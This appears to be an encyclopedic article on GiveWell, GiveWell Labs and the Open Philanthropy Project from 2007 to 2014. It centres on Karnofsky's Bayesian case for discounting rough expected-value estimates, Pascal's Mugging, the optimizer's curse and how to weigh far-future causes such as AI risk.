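# The GiveWell Blog and GiveWell Labs: expected value, cause selection and AI risk, 2007 to 2014

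## GiveWell, its blog and GiveWell Labs

GiveWell is a charity evaluator based in the United States. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded it in 2007 to work out where a donor's money does the most good, and it publishes a short list of recommended charities with the research behind it. Between 2007 and 2014 its staff also used the GiveWell blog to work through, often against readers' objections, how to choose between good deeds when the evidence about some of them is thin. This problem mostly did not arise for the short list.

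Expected value is the average of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, so a grant with one chance in a hundred of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of ten lives. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide harm, such as a very severe pandemic. Expected-value calculations can make work against such risks look enormously valuable, but their inputs are unusually hard to check. Karnofsky wrote essays in 2011 and 2014 on how far to trust this kind of reasoning. In the same period, GiveWell opened GiveWell Labs, an arm that was free to fund work on these risks.

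### Proven charities

GiveWell deliberately kept its original recommendations narrow. GiveWell's *Our Criteria* (2012) describes the charities on its main list as proven, cost-effective, scalable and suited to casual donors without expertise. In practice this meant direct aid to poor people abroad. VillageReach, a health-logistics charity, ranked first from 2009 until late 2011, when the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for insecticide-treated bednets, replaced it. When donors in 2012 let GiveWell choose, it sent 70% of their money to the Against Malaria Foundation, 20% to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, and 10% to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which supports deworming.

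VillageReach lost its place partly because it had received over $2 million through GiveWell's recommendation, and GiveWell judged that it had no short-term need for more. On the blog Marginal Revolution (2011), the economist Alex Tabarrok asked his readers when a charity or an evaluator had last told them that more money wasn't needed. Under GiveWell's test of "room for more funding", an excellent charity may still be a poor choice for further donations.

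In January 2012, GiveWell (2012) stated its preference for evidence explicitly. It found the likelihood of success much easier to evaluate than the potential upside, and it would rather back a project with only a high likelihood of success than one with only a large potential upside. Its staff were also wary of other people's numbers. An investigation in 2011 found major errors in cost-effectiveness estimates that the World Health Organization had published. Karnofsky (2012) recounts in *GiveWell’s Plan for 2012* that this led GiveWell to rethink how it used such figures.

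### The blog and its readers

GiveWell's staff used the blog to explain their reasoning, plans and doubts. Every year they also published GiveWell's self-evaluation there as a series of posts (six in early 2012), with figures for donations, web traffic and the habits of its larger donors. Readers responded in the comments, sometimes at greater length than the post, and the staff replied.

In a comment on GiveWell's review of 2014, a reader asked how much good each dollar of GiveWell's own spending had done. Tyler Heishman of GiveWell replied that the organisation generally avoided calculating this return on investment because the uncertainty was extreme, and he linked to Karnofsky's 2011 essay on expected value. He still gave a rough estimate that about $0.9 million of expenses had led to donations worth some 1.5 million bednets, $7.9 million in cash transfers and 5.2 million deworming treatments,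 which he considered equivalent to saving roughly 6,000 lives. The estimate did not account for what the donors would have done without GiveWell.

GiveWell measured its influence mainly by "money moved", the donations to recommended charities that it could trace to its advice. It reported $5.3 million for 2011 and, in GiveWell (2013), $9.57 million for 2012. The later figures below come from GiveWell's metrics report for 2013 and its review of 2014. From 2012 on, each "year" runs from February to January, so as not to split the giving season.

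| Year | Money moved | GiveWell's expenses | Monthly unique visitors, added up over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $5.3 million | – | – |
| 2012 | $9.57 million | about $0.56 million | 632,660 |
| 2013 | $17.36 million | about $0.96 million | 1,022,410 |
| 2014 | $27.8 million | $1.8 million | 11% fewer than in 2013 |

The number of visitors fell in 2014 after GiveWell dropped some Google advertisements that had mostly drawn people looking for something else. Excluding traffic from advertising, visits rose by 9%.

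Money moved overstates GiveWell's effect in one respect, because it includes redirected giving as well as new giving. In the survey for 2013, 219 larger donors could say what they would otherwise have done, and 160 of them said they would have given the same amount to other organisations. However, the growth seems to have been specific to GiveWell rather than part of a general rise in online donations. In 2011 GiveWell's website processed 42% as much giving as the website of Charity Navigator, a much broader rating service. By 2013 GiveWell's processed slightly more, while Charity Navigator's total had barely grown.

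The audience was small and engaged. In 2011, excluding the foundation Good Ventures and money set aside for Labs, 55 donors gave 70% of the money moved. They tended to be young for major donors and to work in finance or technology. About a quarter of the larger donors who answered the 2013 survey followed the blog regularly, though GiveWell warned that keen readers were more likely to reply. Among donors giving any amount, 23% said they had found GiveWell through the philosopher Peter Singer, and 3% through LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality.

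### Why GiveWell set up Labs

By 2011 GiveWell's staff had come to think that their own rules were causing them to miss good options. Karnofsky (2011) named two constraints in *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, dated 8 September. First, GiveWell had declared its areas of focus in advance and disqualified any charity outside them. Second, it had to choose charities without knowing how much money a recommendation would bring, so it could only pick organisations able to use almost any sum. This ruled out, for example, a group that needed exactly $400,000 for one project.

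GiveWell Labs would consider any giving opportunity, whatever its form or sector. GiveWell planned to spend about 25% of its research time on Labs and 75% on its existing search for aid charities. Donors had committed at least $1 million in advance to whatever Labs might choose.

In a follow-up post, GiveWell gave a second motive for Labs. Its influence came disproportionately from large donors, and people who give more than $1 million a year usually want to fund whole projects, which the standard list did not suit. Labs would enable GiveWell to advise them. In the same post, GiveWell weighed the case for staying "issue-agnostic". Specialists learn from past failures in their field and build up contacts, while a funder who works across every field risks giving on a whim. But a newcomer cannot know which sector holds the best opportunities, and the choice of sector might matter more than any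 later decision. A good sector can also become less promising. GiveWell guessed that medical research for poor countries had been a good cause until the Gates Foundation began funding the best of it.

GiveWell then published five criteria for the opportunities Labs would look for:

1. Upside: the chance that a project goes extremely well, for instance by producing knowledge that many others can use. Delivering bednets by established methods has little of it.
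2. High likelihood of success: a strong record of similar work, which makes it very likely that the project will do a respectable amount of good per dollar.
3. Accountability: specific deliverables, so that GiveWell could recognise a failure, publish it and learn from it.
4. People in whom GiveWell had confidence.
5. Room for more funding: the project would not happen without the money.

GiveWell did not combine these criteria in a formula. Broadly, it wanted a project to have either upside or a high likelihood of success, either accountability or impressive people, and in every case room for more funding. It gave much less weight to leverage, the power of a grant to draw in other donors' money. It also declined to rank projects by their estimated expected good, because it thought this was a poor way to maximise the expected good actually achieved. Karnofsky defended this seemingly paradoxical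 position in his 2011 essay on expected value.

A reader named Brigid saw a problem with the first criterion. Venture capitalists can back long shots because they hold many of them, and a few great successes make up for the failures, but a fund that makes only a handful of grants might have nothing to show. Karnofsky replied that he did not mind looking bad but did mind not learning. Projects with a tiny chance of success and no visible output if they failed made sense only in large numbers, which Labs could not yet afford, but he would happily take big risks that produced something tangible in the short term. His reply is especially relevant to catastrophic risks, because a grant to prevent a rare disaster may never yield a visible result.

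To make this discretion accountable, Karnofsky promised in *GiveWell Labs* to publish the beliefs behind each decision to narrow the field, a full list of the proposals considered and the notes from detailed investigations, except where confidentiality prevented it. He did not promise objective formulas or a review of every idea.

### Good Ventures and the turn to causes

Labs did little in 2011 beyond opening. It later expanded through a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Tuna and Moskovitz planned to give away most of their wealth within their lifetimes. Tuna joined GiveWell's board in April 2011. That December, in a guest post for GiveWell, she announced gifts of $500,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation and $250,000 to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative. In June 2012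 GiveWell announced that the two organisations would act "as a single team" where their interests overlapped, sharing a list of priorities and a process for handling requests. They remained separate legal entities, and each kept full authority over its own money. Karnofsky said the arrangement was unusual, and that one possible reason was that it was a bad idea.

It is unclear whether Good Ventures, the new partner, steered GiveWell away from proven charities. A paper for GiveWell's board that summer proposed relaxing the requirement that giving opportunities be "proven cost-effective", because too few outstanding ones would meet it. In it, GiveWell (2012) noted that the staff had been considering project funding since February 2011, independently of Good Ventures. That date doesn't rule out Good Ventures' influence, since by Tuna's account she had met Karnofsky around the start of that year.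 But the reasons given for Labs are sound regardless of that influence, and GiveWell was always open about wanting to serve very large donors.

The bigger shift was from judging charities to choosing causes. GiveWell's May 2012 post *Strategic cause selection* describes a typical large foundation as picking broad areas such as education or the environment, then consulting people in the field and forming a strategy, then finding and monitoring grantees. GiveWell thought the later steps were sensible enough. Its working hypothesis was that philanthropists chose their areas "from the heart", asking few critical questions, even though that choice probably accounted for most of the variation in how much good they did.

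The post offered a provisional list of what makes a good cause. There should be a large gap between the world as it is and a world one can describe and aim for. The people who would benefit should be unable to get the change by paying for it or by political pressure. Few other strong funders should be working on it, and those few should be getting good results. The successor to Labs, now called Coefficient Giving, uses a shorter list. The Wikipedia article *Coefficient Giving* gives its criteria as importance (how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply), neglectedness (whether others already give it adequate attention and resources) and tractability (how likely a funder is to contribute to significant progress). The first two are recognisable in the 2012 list, but tractability appears there only faintly, in the criterion that other funders be getting good results.

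None of the three requires a track record, so Labs could consider causes that the old process would have excluded. These came to include global catastrophic risks, such as those from advanced AI, although GiveWell had earlier declined to recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity devoted to AI risk. The first grants were more conventional. In 2013, Good Ventures followed Labs' advice and gave $895,000 to organisations outside the top-charity list, for purposes such as research on drug policy and general support for the Center for Global Development, a think tank.

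### The Open Philanthropy Project and after

In 2014 the grants that GiveWell advised Good Ventures to make outside its recommended charities reached $8.1 million. About half of GiveWell's own expenses went to this work, well above the quarter of research time planned at the start. In August of that year GiveWell and Good Ventures renamed Labs the Open Philanthropy Project. GiveWell (2014) explained that the partners wanted a name that belonged to neither of them, and that the project was becoming extremely different from the search for evidence-backed charities. For the time being the project was only a brand, and the people working on it were still employed by either GiveWell or Good Ventures.

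Karnofsky explained in the comments that, under the new name, readers should not assume that Open Philanthropy's positions had the same support as GiveWell's, but should know that where support was missing, the staff had chosen not to aim for it. Another reader, David Moss, objected that the new website committed the project to optimism about economic growth and technology, and he thought this assumption was too large and debatable to leave unexamined. Karnofsky answered that the belief mattered greatly to their priorities and that he had published his reasons for it, but that re-examining it thoroughly enough to have a realistic chance of changing it substantially would take an enormous amount of work. GiveWell's cause-neutral arm therefore relied on some broad judgements that it did not plan to test in depth.

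Open Philanthropy became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Tuna still sits on GiveWell's board, and Hassenfeld, now GiveWell's chief executive, sits on Open Philanthropy's. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024.

GiveWell's blog is still running, and in 2026 it mainly explains the organisation's grantmaking and need for funds. *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that commitment, which comes from the former GiveWell Labs, along with over $400 million in grants in the first half of the year and a research team of 79, up from 38 two years earlier.

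That organisation took the name Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, to reflect its work with many donors besides Good Ventures. In 2012 a reader of the blog guessed that GiveWell and Good Ventures would be moving billions of dollars within a decade. When it changed its name, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014. It began funding work on AI safety in 2015. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports more than 200 grants for technical AI safety research in 2025, totalling $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024.

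## Why rough expected-value estimates should be discounted

Some donors thought GiveWell was too attached to strong evidence. They argued that a rough estimate of a charity's value is still the best guide available if it is as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky answered them in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (August 2011).

He called their method the "explicit expected-value" approach. A donor who follows it multiplies several guesses to get a value per dollar, grants that the result is rough, and then ranks it against other results as if all of them were equally reliable. One of Karnofsky's examples came from Will Crouch (now William MacAskill) of Giving What We Can, a group that promotes giving to effective charities. In 2010 Crouch used a published estimate that deworming costs about $3.40 for each disability-adjusted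 life-year (DALY) it prevents. A DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or to illness weighted by its severity. The charity Deworm the World spent 74% of its budget on deworming programmes, and Crouch supposed that it wasted the rest. The cost rose only to $4.60, still far below the same source's figure for bednets, and he concluded that donors could support the charity without looking into the rest of its work.

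### Restaurants and beers

Karnofsky began with cases where this reasoning seems to go wrong. Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that spending $1,000 on medical research would save two lives. The explicit approach favours the research. It also gives charities an incentive to announce that they work on the highest-value programme and then disclose nothing that might lower the estimate.

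His purest example was a choice between two restaurants. One has 3 reviews averaging 5 stars, and the other has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more, but a ranking by average score puts the first on top. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by readers' reviews, dealt with this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average score of 3.66. For a beer with v reviews averaging R, the formula was:

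score = (v × R + 10 × 3.66) / (v + 10)

With the same numbers, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

The ten imaginary reviews are a simple prior, a belief about quality held before seeing the evidence. BeerAdvocate gave no reason for choosing ten. Karnofsky believed that the site had once used a larger number, and that when it reduced the number, lesser-known beers displaced the mainstream ones at the top of the list. Charities are harder because nobody knows the average to start from. A deworming charity could be compared with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all altruistic spending, and Karnofsky had no figures for any of these.

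### The adjustment

Charities have no review counts, so Karnofsky's model uses the spread of possible error in each estimate instead. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, wrote up the mathematics.

Let the prior for a charity's true value v be a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Let the estimate e equal the true value plus a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation t. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each v after seeing the estimate is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that it would have produced e:

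exp(−(v − m)² / 2s²) × exp(−(e − v)² / 2t²)

The sum of the two exponents is quadratic in v, and completing the square gives another normal distribution, with

mean = (m/s² + e/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²)

variance = 1 / (1/s² + 1/t²)

The new mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the new mean is e / (1 + t²), where e is the estimate and t is the standard deviation of its error. An estimate of 10 then becomes 8 if t is 0.5, 5 if t is 1, and about 0.1 if t is 10.

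Even an unbiased estimate needs correcting. "Unbiased" means that, for a charity of given value, many estimates would average out to the truth, but a donor knows only the estimate and has to infer the value. If outstanding charities are much rarer than ordinary ones, many of the highest estimates will belong to ordinary charities that were overestimated by chance. Toby Ord, a philosopher and the founder of Giving What We Can, agreed with this part of the argument in the comments and compared it to IQ tests, where someone who scores 150 on one test should be expected to score lower on another.

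Karnofsky also posted the essay on LessWrong, as *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, objected there to the charts. When the prior is centred on 0 and a fairly precise estimate on 10, the two curves barely overlap, and he thought people should notice that something was wrong with the assumptions. This is a good objection to the middle case above. With an error of 1, the model puts the chance of an estimate as high as 10 at around one in a trillion, so a careful person would question the prior before settling on 5. But the objection doesn't apply when the error is 10, the case Karnofsky cared about most, because such an estimate is then unsurprising.

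### Pascal's Mugging

In Pascal's Mugging, a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to use magic to harm an enormous number of people if refused. Someone who is 99.99% sure the threat is empty might still value compliance at 0.0001 times the claimed harm, so the mugger can get the money by claiming a greater harm.

Karnofsky's answer was that a larger claim of this kind is also a less certain one. If the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, the error has a standard deviation of about X. Putting e = X and t = X into the formula, with the same prior as before, gives an adjusted value of

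X / (X² + 1)

The adjusted value reaches its maximum of 0.5 at X = 1 and then falls, approaching 1/X. Beyond that point, a bigger threat deserves less attention than a smaller one. At X = 1,000 the formula multiplies the claim by about one in a million, so the cautious-sounding discount of 99.99% leaves a value about a hundred times too high.

In *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* (GiveWell, November 2011), Karnofsky applied the same model to charities. He said he would immediately have suspected a mistake if he had calculated that bednets save a life for $0.0001. He noted that when several independent estimates agree, the error is smaller, so a high figure can count for more.

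The size of the discount depends on how fast the error grows with the estimate, X. Ord doubted that the error should grow as fast as X and suggested X/2 or the square root of X instead. With X/2, the adjusted value still peaks, reaching 1 at X = 2. With the square root, it becomes X / (X + 1), which keeps rising towards 1. Karnofsky replied that the chance of the right answer being zero or less should not shrink merely because a back-of-the-envelope figure is larger, and that only an error proportional to X keeps that chance constant. This seems right for a mugger, who can name any number, but less clearly right for an estimate whose size comes from something well measured, such as the number of people alive.

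### How thick are the tails?

The other assumption is that the prior is normally distributed. A normal distribution has thin tails, so values far from the average are extremely improbable. Karnofsky thought the same analysis would work with a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value is normally distributed and very high values are less rare. Ord objected that the correct distribution in the mugging case is not log-normal either. He later added that the log-normal distribution's upper tail is still too thin, citing the eradication of smallpox and the Green Revolution in agriculture.

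Carl Shulman, another commenter, made the point more strongly. Under a normal prior, the chance of a charity being more than seven standard deviations above the mean is one in hundreds of billions. No evidence could then persuade a donor that smallpox vaccination did 100 times as much good as a very good charity, because fraud or error would always be a more likely explanation. He also argued that a thin-tailed prior has an absurd consequence. If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long and populous future, some past work, such as tracking dangerous asteroids, was immensely cost-effective. A thin-tailed prior rules out charities that effective, so it implies, without any empirical evidence, that humanity is almost certainly doomed.

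Karnofsky conceded that a normal prior over lives saved is unreasonable if taken literally. He still thought more highly of normal and log-normal curves as approximations than Ord did, because they were meant to describe the expected value of a person's actions and the error in estimating it, rather than an either-or event like a catastrophe. He believed, without having proved it, that his broad conclusions would survive most other distributions, and that the crucial question was whether the prior probability of having an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises.

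A standard Cauchy distribution is a useful test, because it sits exactly on that boundary. It looks like a bell curve, but its density is 1 / (π(1 + v²)), so the probability of a value above X falls only in proportion to 1/X. If the error is again normal with standard deviation X, the adjusted value is

∫ v L(v) / (1 + v²) dv ÷ ∫ L(v) / (1 + v²) dv, where L(v) = exp(−(X − v)² / 2X²)

For large X, the true values that matter to the top integral are about as large as X. They are X times as large as ordinary values but about 1/X as probable, so their contribution stays constant as X grows. The ratio approaches (2/√π) times the integral of exp(u²) from 0 to 1/√2, which is about 0.953.

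| Claim X | Adjusted value, normal prior | Adjusted value, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| no limit | approaches 0 | approaches 0.953 |

With a Cauchy prior, larger claims never lower the adjusted value, but they soon stop raising it. If the tails are heavier still, the adjusted value keeps rising with the claim. When the chance of a value above X falls only as 1/√X, for instance, the adjusted value grows roughly as √X, so a mugger can again get any answer by naming a large enough number. The Cauchy result also depends on the prior being symmetric. If the prior allows enormous benefits but no equally enormous harms, the adjusted value grows without limit, though only logarithmically.

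Karnofsky therefore identified the right condition, at least for symmetric priors of this kind, but whether real actions meet it is an empirical question. Shulman and Ord pointed to a few enormous successes, which are evidence about how far the tail extends. Karnofsky pointed out that someone could have calculated enormous value beforehand for many schemes, few of which succeeded. That is evidence about how little of the probability lies in the tail. Rough claims need a heavy discount under all of these priors except the heaviest-tailed. The stronger conclusion, that a more extravagant claim should move a donor less, requires both thin tails and an error that grows with the claim.

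### Expected value as a goal and as a method

Several readers thought the essay conflated two questions. Ord distinguished choosing the option with the highest expected value, which he considered fairly uncontroversial, from calculating that value. He thought Karnofsky had shown only that people should not use unadjusted figures.

In his replies, Karnofsky agreed that he was not attacking expected value as a goal. He aimed to maximise the expected good his giving did and considered himself risk-neutral, so he valued a 1% chance of saving 100 lives as much as saving one for certain. He objected most strongly to unadjusted rough estimates. He also doubted, less strongly, that anyone could usually make the adjustment by formula. He had examined many estimates relevant to giving and had never seen one that included the adjustment.

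Amodei thought this was more than a technical complaint. In his view, expected value can be the right goal and still be a poor method in practice, just as physics could in principle describe the Second World War in terms of elementary particles without helping anyone understand it. His example was promoting the rule of law in a country, which has an expected value, but one that a person will probably judge better by thinking about institutions and incentives than by multiplying probabilities. He also found the language of expected value seductive, because people seem to forget the caveats once there are numbers on the page.

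Jonah Sinick, a GiveWell volunteer, argued for calculation because the best uses of money may be many orders of magnitude better than typical ones, and people often miss such differences when they rely on intuition alone. Another reader, Tobi Fankhänel, cited the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found in 1979 that even crude linear formulas often predict better than experts' overall judgement. Karnofsky replied that such a simple formula is very different from an expected-value calculation, which may be complicated and full of guesses. The distinction is fair, but Dawes's finding still counts against leaving the size of the discount to intuition.

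A former GiveWell analyst who had led work on its main cost-effectiveness models made a related criticism in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). The analyst argued that anyone who can describe a prior can do the calculation, however poorly justified the prior is. If Karnofsky's intuitions could rarely be put into a formula, perhaps they were not priors, and he was recommending ordinary critical thinking under a mathematical name. The analyst still agreed with much of his practical advice. Karnofsky admitted that a gut feeling can be an excuse for believing what one wants, and he hoped that stating his intuitions openly would let others check them. His model explains why unreliable estimates should be discounted, but it doesn't show that intuition will find the right discount.

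### An error in a published estimate

The deworming figure Crouch had used soon provided a test. It came from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), a major joint report by the World Bank, the World Health Organization and two other bodies, funded mainly by the Gates Foundation. The chapter on worms had 18 authors, many of them leading experts, and the report ranked treatment for soil-transmitted worms as the second most cost-effective health measure.

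After corresponding with six scholars over several months, GiveWell's staff obtained the spreadsheet behind the DCP2 estimate for deworming. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* (September 2011) reported five mistakes in the estimate. Correcting them raised the figure from $3.41 to $326.43 per DALY, and the people who had produced the estimate confirmed the major mistakes.

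Nearly all the calculated benefit had come from one symptom, lasting cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. The spreadsheet counted every child at risk of the impairment as having it, which overstated the number of cases twentyfold. It also applied a figure meant for a million children to a group of about 209,000, which overstated the number roughly fivefold again. The official table of severity weights also had two entries swapped, so the impairment had a weight of 0.463 instead of 0.024, on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death.

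GiveWell did not adopt the corrected figure, because the DCP2 method left out long-term benefits. Its own best estimate was $30 to $80 per DALY, about 9 to 23 times the published cost, and deworming remained promising at that level. Crouch's allowance for waste had changed the cost by about a third. The main uncertainty was in the number he started from, and no discount for the charity's inefficiency could have accounted for it.

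The investigation showed that an estimate from a prestigious source could be wrong by a factor of nearly 100 without an outside expert noticing, so it is reasonable to allow for large errors when the calculations are not public. One bad estimate doesn't establish how common such errors are, however. GiveWell chose this one partly because it looked too good, and had not examined other DCP2 estimates as closely.

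### The optimizer's curse

Estimates that come top of a ranking deserve particular suspicion. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer’s curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased, because that option is likely to rank first partly through a favourable error. The Effective Altruism Forum's article *Optimizer’s curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options all have a true value of zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

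Like Karnofsky's essay, which doesn't use the term "optimizer's curse", Smith and Winkler proposed combining each estimate with a prior and ranking the options by the adjusted values. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician whose own paper, published a year after theirs, also used Bayesian analysis says their treatment was better. If all the estimates are equally reliable and share a prior, the adjustment lowers the donor's expectations but leaves the order unchanged. It can change the choice only when some estimates are less reliable than others, as when a donor compares bednets with work to prevent a rare catastrophe.

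GiveWell still faces this problem. Noah Haber, a winner of GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work, argued that the curse biased GiveWell towards programmes with uncertain evidence. He proposed ranking programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile of the possible results. GiveWell replied in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, published in December 2023, that it already discounted the inputs, so his method would penalise the same uncertainty twice. For example, follow-ups to one deworming trial found that treated children later earned 10% more a year, but GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect.

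The staff choose these discounts by judgement, without specifying formal priors, much as Karnofsky had recommended. But they now put a number on each discount so that critics can dispute it. They also found that they had sometimes taken noisy data literally. For example, their model reduced the value of bednets by 59% in Chad and by 14% in neighbouring Nigeria to account for insecticide resistance, a gap they thought implausibly large. They acknowledged that they do not know whether the adjustments make their estimates more accurate, because they rarely observe the true values.

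### When the probabilities are given

Tiny chances of vast benefits would still pose some difficulties even if estimates were better. In *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson introduces a case he calls Dyson's Wager. A donor with $2,000 can fund either bednets that will certainly prevent one death or speculative research into computing with a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research will probably achieve nothing, but it has a tiny chance of enabling an enormous number of good lives.

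Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that such a gamble is better than the certain benefit whenever its prize is large enough. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary* of the paper, one of his arguments is that anyone who denies this must accept that, somewhere between certainty and the tiny chance, there are two almost equal probabilities where no prize at the lower one, however large, is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one. Judgements would then depend on differences in probability too small to measure.

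Wilkinson takes the probabilities and values as given, whereas Karnofsky's essay is about how far to believe them. The two positions are compatible, since a donor could accept Wilkinson's principle and still refuse the mugger because the threat is worth almost nothing after adjustment. But if the right prior has heavy enough tails, some long shots will keep an enormous expected value after the adjustment, and a risk-neutral donor who follows the formula will have no reason to refuse them. Karnofsky wrote that he trusted his informal objections more than the framework and would probably keep resisting such arguments even if the framework proved flawed. His resistance would then rest on common sense alone, and he would need an answer to Wilkinson's argument.

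## Comparing causes: sequence thinking, cluster thinking and the far future

Donors can check roughly how many deaths bednets prevent, but not how much a grant made today will matter to people living in the year 2500, who may greatly outnumber the people alive now. Discounting unreliable estimates gives donors reason to be wary of a huge figure for such a grant, but doesn't settle how to compare the grant with bednets, which also have long-run effects. Karnofsky worked on this problem in GiveWell posts in 2013 and 2014.

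### Flow-through effects

Flow-through effects are the indirect and long-run consequences of a good deed, beyond its intended benefit. A child who survives malaria may grow up to teach, trade or invent something, and so help people the donor never considered. In GiveWell's *Flow-through effects* (2013), Karnofsky argued that such effects are probably good on the whole and might exceed the direct benefits. As evidence, he noted that life has improved on nearly every measure since the Industrial Revolution, and that rich countries do better than poor ones on health, education and civil rights. He concluded that the most important problem is not always the best one to fund, because progress on one problem helps with others. For example, a donor who cared only about women's education might conceivably do best by funding bednets.

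Nick Beckstead, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, doubted this. He reasoned that if solving one problem helps people ten times as much as solving another, its indirect effects should also be about ten times as large, so the ranking stays the same. Karnofsky replied with an example. A donor has a 10% chance of solving Problem X, which would save 1,000 lives, or a 0.1% chance of solving Problem Y, which would save a million. Counting only direct effects, working on X saves 100 lives in expectation and working on Y saves 1,000. But if each person saved has a 1% chance of tackling the remaining problem, with the same odds of success as the donor, then solving X produces about ten people who try to solve Y, and their combined chance of success is about 1%.

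Karnofsky concluded that this makes X about ten times better than Y. He seems to have overlooked the 90% chance that the donor never solves X. With that chance included, work on X is worth 100 + (10% × 1% × 1,000,000) = 1,100 lives, against about 1,000 for Y. In this example, indirect effects erase Y's tenfold advantage but put X only slightly ahead. Beckstead objected that the example was an edge case, and Karnofsky conceded that it applied only to all-or-nothing successes that change the world.

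Toby Ord pointed out that showing that indirect effects are good is far from showing that they are large. Karnofsky agreed that a dollar given to an effective health charity does more good than a dollar added to a poor country's income. He had meant only that such comparisons are less clear than they look.

In an August 2013 call, available as *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013), Beckstead, Carl Shulman, Robert Wiblin and Paul Christiano urged Karnofsky to study long-run effects directly, for example by investigating what lower infant mortality does to a country over 50 or even 1,000 years. Karnofsky thought the question very important but did not expect an answer firm enough to change GiveWell's priorities. GiveWell's staff had already read research on whether parents have fewer children when more of them survive, and found the studies too weak to settle the question. Karnofsky cared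 less about whether a rough calculation showed one cause to be 10 or 1,000 times better than about whether he could trust that it was at least 1.5 times better.

### How much the far future should count

In GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future* (2014), Karnofsky broadly accepted that most of the good donors do may come through future generations. He wrote that without this belief he would probably favour aid to poor people and take more interest in animal welfare. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste" went further, arguing that so many people could live if humanity settled space that the mere possibility outweighs all other considerations. Karnofsky saw no obvious flaw in this reasoning, but he gave it only limited weight because it depended on speculation about a distant future.

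Karnofsky also denied that valuing the future determines what to fund. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should above all reduce existential risk, which he defined to include anything that stops humanity far short of its potential. Karnofsky thought that lasting stagnation would therefore count, and that almost anything that makes people more capable might reduce the risk. In his view, a donor who sees no reliable way to make an enormous difference may do best, even for the far future, by doing a small amount of reliable good now. His main evidence was that the developments that look best in retrospect, such as the steam engine, mostly came from people pursuing tangible improvements, and he knew of few great benefits from attempts to shape the distant future. This evidence is only suggestive, because few people have made such attempts.

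In an email exchange (Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser 2014), Eliezer Yudkowsky called it wildly unreasonable to expect the charity that saves the most lives per dollar today also to be the best one for the far future. Karnofsky replied that he was making a different claim, that someone who understands malaria but not the far future should give to fight malaria until they know more. Similarly, he argued, a good dentist who knows nothing about Africa but wants to spend a week helping it should probably spend the week working as a dentist. Yudkowsky thought this much more reasonable. It is sound advice for a donor with two hours a year to spend choosing, but Karnofsky acknowledged that it was more debatable for someone as well informed as he was by 2013.

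Beckstead argued that the far future could outweigh other considerations even for people who think creating a life matters less than saving one. For example, managing climate change badly might make a very long future 1% worse without causing extinction. In *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Karnofsky replied that 1% improvements were a reason to help people broadly, perhaps with bednets. He also thought that valuing the prevention of extinction at only five times the world's population would lead to most of the same choices as using Bostrom's vast numbers.

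Beckstead first said that this lower value would make refuges (shelters for surviving a catastrophe) an obviously bad idea, but then he did the calculation. If there are 10 billion people, the risk of doom is 1%, and a $1 billion refuge removes a thousandth of that risk, the refuge is worth 5 × 10 billion × 1% × 0.001 = 500,000 lives, or $2,000 per life. He doubted that refuges would work this well, but the calculation supports Karnofsky's point because the result depends more on how well refuges work than on exactly how large the future might be.

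Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argued in a comment that what matters is how good the future is, not how soon it arrives, and that it is controversial whether faster technological progress makes the far future better. Karnofsky agreed. That leaves a gap in Karnofsky's case for flow-through effects, because faster development is a main way bednets are supposed to help later generations.

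### Vaccines against space colonization

A month earlier, in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, Karnofsky had explained why he refused to let one argument dominate. Sequence thinking means basing a decision on a single model built from a chain of best guesses. Cluster thinking means weighing several models and limiting how much the uncertain ones count.

In his main example, Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, and Charity B does basic research to improve the odds that humanity eventually colonizes space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives A saves per dollar, then halves the figure for weak evidence and halves it again for doubts about the organization. For B, they multiply the improvement in the odds of colonization by the value of colonization in lives, and divide by the cost. They then discount the result by 95% for speculation, 75% for doubts about the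 organization, 80% because experts seem to prefer A, and another 95% because charities like A have a better record.

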